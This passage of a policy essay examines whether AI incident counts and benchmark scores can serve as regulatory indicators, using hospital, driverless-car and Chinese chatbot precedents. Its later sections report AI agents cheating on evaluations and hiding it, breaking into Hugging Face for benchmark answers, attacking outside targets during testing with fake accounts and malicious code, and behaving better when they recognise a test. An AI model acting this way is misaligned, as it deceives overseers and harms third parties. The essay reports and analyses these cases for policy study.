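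A developer's number of incident reports will also be less visible than a hospital's readmission rate. CMS published each hospital's rates three years before the first penalties. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized totals, which can't be used to rank developers. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

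The hospital evidence is therefore a poor guide to the effects of the reporting duties alone. It is more relevant where a company's permission to sell its product depends on a number, and where reporting harms the company for reasons outside the reporting clause.

### China's pass rates for chatbots

China requires companies to assess the security of a generative AI service before offering it to the public. In February 2024, a national standards committee set out how to do this in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document includes three numerical tests of a model's answers.

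| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Answers to a sample of questions covering all the listed risks | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5 percent refused |

A company that misses these marks can't show that its service is ready for release. The third test is a balancing measure, because a chatbot that refused everything would easily pass the second test, and perhaps the first, but would fail the third. If the company tested its model on 300 answerable questions, the model could refuse no more than 15.

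Deciding what is "acceptable" is partly a political judgement. The first category of prohibited content is anything that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the state. The questions a model should answer cover subjects including China's political system, history and culture. Without a limit on refusals, a cautious developer might block these subjects altogether.

Unlike HRRP's moving target, these thresholds are fixed, so a company knows in advance what score it needs, and every company can pass. But the incentive is concentrated around the threshold. Raising the share of acceptable answers from 89 to 90 percent could decide whether a product launches, while going from 90 to 99 percent brings no further benefit under the standard. The company also compiles the question banks itself, which makes the scores easier to game than hospital claims.

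### Permits and accident targets

Companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars in the state, and they have to report collisions to it. The state sets no accident rate at which a company loses its permit. The DMV can suspend a permit if it judges the cars unsafe, so the effect of each report depends on the officials who read it.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, shows how much one crash can matter. In August 2023, after several collisions, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in San Francisco. That October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran into her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information,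 including by not disclosing the dragging at first.

The federal road safety agency later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. The suspension cost Cruise far more because it took the company's driverless taxis off California's roads. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, though it also cited competition and the cost of expanding. A rival could have concluded that hiding details is ruinous, or drawn the opposite lesson that a single reported crash can put a company out of business.

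In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, propose a system that would rely more on outcomes. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check the results and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that fell short.

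Suppose a government allowed at most two serious injuries per million driverless taxi trips. One private regulator might require better sensors, while another might limit speeds in heavy rain. Officials would not have to know which was better. That matters to Hadfield and Clark, who argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail themselves.

But the target would repeat HRRP's problem in a stronger form. Both the taxi company and its regulator would benefit if fewer injuries counted as serious, and the regulator would depend on the company's fees. Hadfield and Clark recognize that companies could capture their regulators, so they want the government to oversee the regulators. The proposal would work only if officials could measure injuries without relying on the company or its regulator.

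### What a report can cost anyway

Reporting an incident can hurt a company even under a statute that fines only the failure to report, partly because the report may reveal a breach of another duty in the same law. The EU also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a report might show that a provider had failed to do so. In California and New York, an incident could reveal that a developer had broken its own framework. New York's reporting office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who brings the cases. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report to the Commission is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission can still ask further questions.

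In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. An open letter to EU leaders urged the Commission to follow such requests, if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. A developer might therefore want its incident count to be low, although no clause of the Act sets a penalty for each incident.

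Lawsuits and publicity add to the cost. New York's act gives victims no new right to sue, but they can still sue under ordinary law, and customers may leave once an incident becomes known. The federal bill would reduce these costs the most, because neither courts nor government agencies could use a report against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still use the report to prevent harm, and victims could still sue on evidence obtained independently.

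A simple calculation shows when these costs outweigh the fine. Let *R* be what it costs a developer to report an incident, including legal fees and lost customers. If it stays silent, there is a probability *q* that the authorities find out. It then pays a fine *F*, and *S* for the scandal and lawsuits that follow. On cost alone, it should report only if

**R < q(F + S)**

Suppose reporting would cost $5 million, exposure would cost $10 million, and the chance of exposure is one in five. The expected cost of silence is then $2 million.

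| Maximum fine | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | $2.2 million | Stay silent |
| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | $2.6 million | Stay silent |
| Federal bill, 60 days late: $120 million | $26 million | Report |

With these invented figures, the state fines barely affect the decision. Better detection would do more to encourage reporting. If the chance of exposure were one in two, silence would cost $5.5 million even under California's fine, and reporting would be slightly cheaper. Both states let members of the public report incidents. In California they can do so through a confidential website, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. California also protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. Outsiders sometimes notice incidents first. When OpenAI agents took over a German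 wiki, independent researchers discovered it before OpenAI or the AI Office did, according to The Next Web.

The calculation leaves out conscience and the risk of criminal charges, both of which favor reporting. But it shows that the comparison with HRRP still holds for *R*, which is to a developer what the penalty for one more readmission is to a hospital. *R* can give the developer a reason to keep the count down even if the legislature never intended that.

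### Hospitals and AI developers

HRRP covers roughly 2,900 hospitals, while the reporting laws are aimed mainly at a handful of large developers. This difference alone rules out most of the methods researchers used to study HRRP. Ziedan and Kaestner needed many hospitals on both sides of the penalty threshold, and Gupta needed hospitals with different risks of a penalty. With five developers, one company's bad year could look like a trend.

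Independent records of harm are also scarcer for AI than for hospitals. Medicare has records of patients' deaths, whatever the hospital reports. If someone dies after following a chatbot's advice, the death certificate will not mention the chatbot. Driverless cars are easier to study, because police, insurers and the people in other vehicles produce their own records of a crash. For frontier models, most of the information comes from the companies. Uuk describes an open letter that criticises the most demanding EU duties for relying on providers' own declarations.

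Medicare claims show how many patients a hospital treated as well as how many came back. AI incident reports in California and New York need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't have to include how much the model was used, so three incidents at a company with a billion users would look the same as three at a company with a million.

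AI products also change faster than hospitals. HRRP penalties are now based on two years of hospital stays. A heart failure ward changes little in that time, but a developer may replace its main model several times. A penalty for past incidents might therefore arrive when the model that caused them is no longer in use, and a fall in incidents could reflect a new model, different users or both.

AI is easier to study in one respect, though, because a developer can keep an old model and give it the same test as its successor. Researchers can't observe how the heart failure patients sent home in 2010 would have fared without HRRP. The developer may also have records of conversations in which something went wrong. A regulator with access to the old models and these records could make comparisons that were impossible for HRRP, but none of these laws requires developers to provide that access routinely.

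## Using incident counts as an indicator

None of the reporting laws fines a developer for each incident, but a legislator could add such a penalty in one sentence. Whether it reduced harm would depend on how closely the number of reports follows the number of harmful events. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice about their medication. This appears in a regulator's count only if the person comes to harm, somebody notices the harm and traces it to the chatbot, the event meets the legal definition, and the developer reports it.

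### From harm to report

A penalty on the count gives the developer a reason to act at all five steps.

| Step | What a regulator would want | What would also lower the count |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | Make the system safer | Turn away vulnerable users, including those it would have helped |
| Someone notices | Monitor more closely | Review fewer conversations |
| Someone traces it to the AI system | Investigate the cause | Blame the user, or stop investigating early |
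| It meets the legal definition | Treat doubtful cases as incidents | Read the definition narrowly |
| The developer reports it | Report promptly | Wait, or say nothing |

From the second step on, doing what a regulator would want raises the count. A developer that monitors closely and reports doubtful cases will therefore pay more in penalties than a careless one whose product is equally dangerous.

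The losses also compound, so most harmful events can fail to reach the regulator even if no single step fails badly. If 80 percent of events get through each of the last four steps, the regulator learns of only 41 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Now suppose that a developer's system gets much worse while its reporting deteriorates.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 200 |
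| Share reported | 80% | 40% |
| Incident count | 80 | 80 |
| Incidents missing from the count | 20 | 120 |

At $100,000 per report, the developer pays $8 million in both years. If it had kept reporting 80 percent of incidents, it would have paid $16 million in the second year. A rival that caused 100 incidents and reported 90 would pay $9 million, more than the developer pays in the second year, when it causes 200.

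Comparing companies therefore requires some idea of what share of its incidents each one reports. If company A files 80 reports and company B files 60, B has had fewer incidents only if its reporting rate is more than three-quarters of A's. If A reports 80 percent of its incidents, for example, B would have to report more than 60 percent of its own, and the two counts don't show whether it does.

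Companies already have reasons not to write incidents down. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) looks back on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. Companies have contributed much less to it than its founder had hoped, which McGregor blames on lawsuits. A frank account of what went wrong helps engineers prevent a repeat, but a court can order the company to give it to a victim's lawyers. Many companies instead collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models, without calling any of them incidents. These records may be useful for safety, but they could also work like observation stays, letting a company handle an event under a label that isn't counted.

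Harm is harder to trace to one system when several are involved. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* says that draft EU guidance on serious incidents assumed that one system causes one event, and warns that interactions between systems can produce harm that builds up over many events. Incidents also become harder to count. About 700 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that charges a fixed amount per incident has to specify whether that attack counts as one incident or 700.

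### Which OpenAI incidents had to be reported?

Regulators and lawyers spent much of autumn 2026 arguing over which of OpenAI's incidents the company had to report to the EU's AI Office.

| Incident in 2026 | What happened | Formal report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring | Agents took over a dormant website and made about 18,000 posts | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | Agents flooded a registry of software packages with uploads | No |
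| Australian health portal, June | Breach of a government website | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | Agents broke into part of the platform's infrastructure | Yes |

The RubyGems case shows that an incident can be noticed months before it is publicly traced to its source. The registry's operators saw the problem immediately. They suspended new registrations for four days from May 12 and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The public did not learn that OpenAI's agents were responsible until independent researchers published their findings in September.

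Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson then confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, there may have been no serious incident to report, though the operators still had to clean up.

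The law does not settle what counts as an incident. In an analysis also published by LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, Bastians and Herbosch point out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems with a particular use. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face could only plausibly count as harm to property, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding, and it is unclear whether they cover near misses.

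OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets a reporting deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web notes that there is no obvious deadline for an incident like the one on the German wiki, where agents behaved in ways nobody intended but caused no demonstrated harm.

It isn't clear how many reports OpenAI filed. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. A count based on these articles could include either one or two reports from OpenAI for the same events.

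A Taiwanese news report, 黃 (2026), *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, also describes a disagreement about whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official said it does apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened here because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic had both answered the Commission's questions about their incidents by late November, but a spokesperson refused to publish the number of incidents.

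In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations would concern the Hugging Face breach and attacks by an Anthropic model on three other organisations during testing. Both companies had publicly acknowledged that their models were responsible. They may still deserve investigation, but other developers could conclude that admitting an incident is what attracts regulators.

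The EU had no penalty per incident at the time of the dispute, yet the count was already uncertain. A developer could defend a total of one, two or more under different reasonable readings of the law, and a penalty would give it a financial reason to choose the lowest. The dispute does not show what effect such a penalty would have in practice.

California may soon face the opposite problem, because its incident count could rise when the definition gets broader. An executive order requires state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI wants developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the legislature adopted a broader definition, the state's annual total could jump even if no model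 behaved worse.

### Dividing by exposure

Even a complete count of incidents means little without knowing how much the AI was used. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that if reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, but people may also be detecting more failures, reporting more of them, or using AI twice as much. Suppose a chatbot causes 80 incidents in 10 million sessions one year and 120 in 30 million the next. The rate has fallen from 8 to 4 incidents per million sessions, but a developer charged a fixed penalty per incident would pay 50 percent more.

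The same difficulty affects general figures on AI harm. Incidents in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rose by almost 50 percent between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The database is compiled from news reports, so the rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it.

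For most applications of AI, nobody publishes how much it is used. Employers do not have to disclose when they use AI to help screen job applicants, and the companies that sell the software do not report how many decisions it affects. Nearly every large employer uses such software, but that is little help in estimating the total, because one may screen a thousand applicants and another a million.

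Calculating an incident rate also requires choosing a unit of exposure. For hospitals, Santoro considers dividing by every output an AI system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to its advice, or every patient encounter in which it is active. If a system produces 300 outputs per hospital stay and contributes to two injuries over 1,000 stays, the rate is 2 per 1,000 stays, or about 7 per million outputs. If the vendor reprogrammed the system to produce 600 outputs per stay, the rate per output would halve without making patients any safer. A penalty on a rate therefore gives companies a reason to inflate exposure as well as to hide incidents, so the regulator should pick a unit that is hard to inflate.

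Miles driven are such a unit, because a company has to put a car on the road to add a mile. Driverless cars also suit incident counting at most of the other steps. A crash leaves a damaged vehicle and often a witness, the company's sensors record it, and it is usually clear which car was involved. Santoro calls driverless cars the one area of AI where the exposure problem largely does not exist.

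Changes to reporting rules can still make the counts misleading. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 narrowed this requirement. Companies no longer had to report a driverless car's minor crash if they could expect the damage to be $1,000 or less. A crash involving driver assistance no longer had to be reported just because a vehicle needed to be towed away.

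Suppose a driverless taxi company had 50 reportable crashes a month under the old rule, 15 of them below the new damage threshold. Its count would fall by 30 percent under the new rule with no change in its driving. An analyst could correct for this by removing minor crashes from the earlier months, if the old reports describe the damage in enough detail, but could not add back the minor crashes that companies stopped reporting. National totals from before and after June 2025 are therefore not directly comparable, and a drop between them is not evidence of safer cars.

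Rates per mile for serious crashes are more informative, in part because serious crashes are hard for a company to leave out of its reports. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes per mile with a suspected serious injury or worse than estimated for human drivers in the same areas, and 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

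The comparison has limits. The study came from Waymo, and its data cover one company in a few cities through January 2025, so the result may not hold for a rival or for a snowy city. Human drivers also underreport crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property or 32 percent of those that cause an injury. If a driverless company reports every injury crash, comparing its reports with police records would make human drivers look about a third safer than they are, so researchers have to estimate the missing crashes.

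Deaths are the hardest outcome to miss, but they are too rare to measure over 56.7 million miles. The United States had about 1.26 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. At that rate, a company would expect about 0.7 deaths over this distance and could easily have none by luck. A regulator has to choose between minor crashes, which are common enough to give a stable rate but easy to leave out, and deaths, which are counted reliably but take hundreds of millions of miles to accumulate.

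### What happened when officials faced a penalty for deaths

The closest evidence on penalising a count of accidents comes from China. In 2004, the central government began setting each province ceilings for several categories of accidental death. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling risked losing their chance of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) tested whether the reported numbers could be trusted.

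The method relied on officials being unable to control accidents precisely. A province with a ceiling of 1,000 deaths might improve its roads and expect about 1,000, but whether it ends the year with 995 or 1,005 is mostly luck. Across many provinces and years, about as many totals should therefore fall just above the ceilings as just below them. If officials adjust the figures, totals that should have been slightly above the ceiling will be reported as slightly below it.

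| Reported deaths as a share of the ceiling | Invented pattern without manipulation | Invented pattern with manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 96 to 98% | 20 provinces | 20 provinces |
| 98 to 100% | 20 provinces | 36 provinces |
| 100 to 102% | 20 provinces | 4 provinces |
| 102 to 104% | 20 provinces | 20 provinces |

Fisman and Wang found that the number of reported totals drops sharply at the ceiling in every category of death. Better safety would lower the totals but should not leave a gap just above the ceiling. Some real safety measures could contribute to the gap, such as closing a dangerous mine in December when a province is near its ceiling, but manipulation is the more natural explanation.

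We can't tell from the gap how many deaths officials hid. An official could get a province from 1,005 to 999 by taking only six deaths out of the count, and could move them into the next year or another category instead of deleting them. The gap also doesn't show that the whole program failed. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. Fisman and Wang take this as a sign that incentives at the two levels reinforced each other, though the same incentives would also have given city officials a reason to hide deaths. They found no evidence that provinces inflated deaths to get a more generous ceiling the following year.

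Deaths are about as hard to conceal as any harm, yet officials seem to have manipulated death counts when their careers depended on the total. They could do this because they had influence over the records. AI developers have even more control, since they hold the conversation logs and decide what to investigate. The comparison best fits rules with a fixed threshold. A charge for every report would give every developer a reason to report less, however many incidents it had, but it would not make reported counts bunch at one number.

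Less dramatic harms, such as workplace injuries, can go uncounted. American employers have to log serious injuries, and a high injury rate can raise their insurance costs or lose them contracts. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) matched the official survey in Michigan against other records, such as compensation claims, and estimated that the survey missed about two-thirds of work-related injuries and illnesses.

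Underreporting on that scale would matter less if every employer did it equally. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injuries in 38 construction contractors' official logs with those in medical insurance records. Contractors where workers described a poor attitude to safety left out 81 percent of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47 percent at contractors where workers described a good one.

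At those shares, a contractor with a poor attitude and 100 injuries would log 19, while one with a good attitude and 40 injuries would log 21. Under a penalty based on logged injuries, the safer company would pay more. The study does not show that financial pressure caused the underreporting, since managers who are careless about safety may also be careless about paperwork. But either cause would have the same effect on a ranking, and there is no obvious reason why AI developers would be different.

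### The case for counting

People who favour counts can point out that some harms are hard to hide. A company could conceal a fatal crash only if the police, the victim's family and the insurers all stayed quiet. Cruise's failure to disclose that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian came out within weeks. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems before it knew whose models were responsible. A developer may therefore expect severe harm to outsiders to come out anyway, in which case it is better off reporting first.

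High reporting rates are also possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. At least ten reporting systems contribute to the total, and air traffic staff supply some reports that would otherwise be missing. But airlines aren't fined for these collisions. The same paper notes that reporting systems are rarely meant to serve both learning and punishment, because the prospect of a fine discourages reporting.

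A rising count can also reflect better reporting. If true incidents stay at 100 while the share reported goes from 40 to 80 percent, the count doubles and engineers learn about 40 more failures. A regulator that penalised every increase would also punish developers whose counts rose because they reported more fully. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Bloomberg Government that companies can reduce their legal risk by reporting, because a record of learning from incidents helps them show in court that they acted reasonably. McGregor is more pessimistic about how companies see that risk, and contributions to the AI Incident Database so far support that view.

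These arguments are strongest for a short list of severe events that outsiders can see and trace, and for which exposure is known. A serious injury caused by a driverless car fits that description, but a chatbot worsening a user's depression does not, because the family may never learn about the conversations and a doctor would have no reason to ask. The RubyGems attack falls in between, since the victims noticed it in a day or so but it took four months for the public to learn who was responsible.

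The ratio of serious to minor incidents is a rough check on whether a falling count reflects better safety or worse reporting. For example, a driverless taxi company might report 10 serious crashes and 200 minor ones in one year, then 10 and 100 over the same distance the next. If minor and serious crashes have similar causes, better safety should have reduced both, so it is more likely that the company stopped reporting half of its minor crashes. However, the company may have fixed a fault that caused only minor crashes.

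## Using benchmark scores as an indicator

A benchmark score avoids the main weaknesses of an incident count. The tester sets the tasks and sees every answer, so nobody has to notice a harm, trace it and decide to report it. Two companies' models can take the same test, so their scores can be compared without estimating exposure. A regulator that doubts a result can repeat the test on a stored copy of the model. The score is also available before release, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for something to go wrong.

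The drawback is that a score covers only a sample of tasks, while the public cares about how the model behaves outside that sample. If a penalty or a permit depends on the score, as with China's pass rates for chatbots, a developer can gain by raising the score without reducing the harm. This can happen in at least four ways, even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

| How the score rises | What happens | What would expose it |
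|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer tests many versions and submits the one with the best score | The score drops when someone repeats the test |
| Contamination | The developer trains the model on the test tasks or close copies | The model does worse on newly written tasks |
| Test recognition | The model behaves better when it recognises a test | The model does worse in use, or in a test it can't recognise |
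| Neglect of untested behaviour | Training improves the tested behaviour at the expense of another | Users complain, or someone tests the other behaviour |

### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose that a rule requires chatbots to refuse at least 90 percent of harmful requests. A developer has 20 versions of its chatbot, each of which would refuse 88 percent in the long run, so none of them meets the standard. The benchmark contains 260 requests, and a version's score on it varies by chance with a standard error of

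**√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 260) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percentage points**

A single version therefore has about a one in six chance of reaching 90 percent by luck. If the developer tests all 20 and submits the best, chance alone will on average raise the reported score by 1.87 standard errors, or 3.7 points, from 88 percent to nearly 92 percent.

| Versions tested | Average gain from luck | Chance that at least one passes |
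|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 3 | 1.7 points | 40% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 58% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 97% |
| 50 | 4.5 points | Over 99% |

A developer gets most of the gain from the first few versions. The calculation assumes that the scores vary independently, but versions of one model tend to fail on the same requests, which would make the gain smaller.

Selection can also find a version that really is better. If the versions' true refusal rates also varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best scorer out of 20 would score about 5.3 points above the average, and half of that difference would be real. Testing 20 versions and releasing the best is sensible engineering, but the score the developer reports will still be too high.

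The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that a few companies had tested many versions privately and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release. The researchers wanted the platform to publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

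LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the platform had room for. It rejected the suggestion that private testing could add 100 points or more to a score, because that number came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes. On the platform's scale, an 11-point lead over an equally good model means winning 51.6 percent of contests instead of 50. LMArena also argued that the gain fades as new users vote and that helping companies find their best model is good.

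Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the policy gave companies a strong incentive to game the rankings, and he complained that LMArena's first reply skipped this point, which he found the most interesting. LMArena has since made a small concession. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, the platform will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

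LMArena's best argument does not apply to a fixed benchmark, because no new votes arrive to correct the score. The chatbot in the example would keep its 92 percent until someone tested it again on new requests, when it would score about 88. A small gain can also matter more under a rule than on a leaderboard, since it may decide whether a product can be sold. However, the Arena measures which answers people like, so the dispute is evidence about selection in general and does not show that anyone has inflated a safety score.

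### Training on the test

A developer can also raise a score by training the model on the benchmark's own tasks, which researchers call *contamination*. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet and many benchmarks are posted there. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful requests and a chatbot normally refuses 80 percent of such requests. If 300 of the 1,000 were in its training data and it has learned to refuse all 300, its score will be 86 percent. It will still answer 20 percent of the harmful requests that users write in their own words.

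Training on data that closely resembles a benchmark's questions can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 questions similar to those people ask on Chatbot Arena. The model won 23.5 percent of its comparisons when the mixture contained no Arena data and 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of it. Developers do not have equal access to this data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the platform, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received 29.7 percent between them.

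LMArena objected that ArenaHard is not the Arena. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions, and an AI model judges the answers instead of human voters. That is a fair criticism of a claim about the leaderboard, but a regulator would probably use something closer to ArenaHard, since fixed questions and automatic marking make a test easy to repeat. The win rates do not show how much of the improvement would carry over to other kinds of questions. Some of it may be real, just as a pupil who practises past papers learns some mathematics.

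Models sometimes cheat on benchmarks by looking for the answers. According to Arnold and Llerena, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so to get the answers to the benchmark they were working on. Less dramatic cheating is common. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena quote its finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". One model was supposed to update a web app but instead produced a screenshot of a fake version.

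The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found much the same on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI uses "cheating" to mean things like searching online for an existing solution or writing known answers into a program, and it does not assume that the model intends to deceive.

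When a model cheats on some runs, its score depends on how the tester treats them. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, 12 of them by cheating. Its score is 60 percent if the tester doesn't notice the cheating, 48 percent if the 12 count as failures, and 55 percent if the tester leaves them out. METR had a similar problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when its measurement of the model's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs.

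Cheating can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the test. If a rule requires a medical chatbot to answer 95 percent of questions correctly, cheating could get an unsafe product approved. If a rule restricts models that can carry out a cyberattack, a model that cheats may look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. The tester would have to read the transcripts to find out whether the model cheated. AISI does this by hand for the capability evaluations it publishes.

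### Recognising the test

English hospitals brought in extra staff for the period when officials measured waiting times. Similarly, an AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently during the test, even if its developer didn't instruct it to.

The clearest recent evidence followed an accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It exceeded the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

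Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the incident for AISI with a simulated internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They put several models in the position Mythos 5 had been in just before the attack and let them continue. Every model whose results the researchers considered usable continued the attack at least some of the time, except Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the comparison.

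They also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each of which tempted a model to attack someone outside the task, and ran eight models through them. The next table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

| Model | Attack rate | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |
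| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | In 89% of runs it wrote that its tools' results were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | It often reached its limit on text length before finishing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | In 24% of runs it wrote that its tools' results were fabricated |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | It suspected a test of its behaviour much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Same as Opus 5 |
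| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Same as Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |

The attack rate of Anthropic's models fell from 60 percent to almost nothing within a few models. But Mythos 5 noted in only 2 percent of runs that the exercise might be testing its conduct rather than its skill, and the three later Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the lower attack rates to better-behaved models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

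The next table uses invented numbers to show why the attack rate alone is inconclusive. The older model rarely recognises a test, while the newer one nearly always does. There are two possible reasons for the newer model's low score.

| | Older model | Newer model, if it only recognises tests better | Newer model, if it behaves better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it recognises the test | 2% | 98% | 98% |
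| Attack rate when it recognises the test | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Attack rate when it does not | 60% | 60% | 1% |
| Attack rate the tester measures | 59% | 1% | 1% |
| Attack rate in similar situations in real use | 60% | 60% | 1% |

The two newer models get the same score, although one is 60 times as likely to attack in real use. In 100 runs, a model would fail to recognise the test in only about two, far too few for a tester to tell the models apart using those runs alone. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the tester would put that run in the wrong group.

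The attack rate may be too low if a model holds back because it believes its conduct is being judged, or too high if it attacks because it believes the target is fake and sees no victim. The second belief makes GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent hard to interpret. That belief is not a complete excuse, because the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 had been wrong in July when it described the real people it was attacking as simulated.

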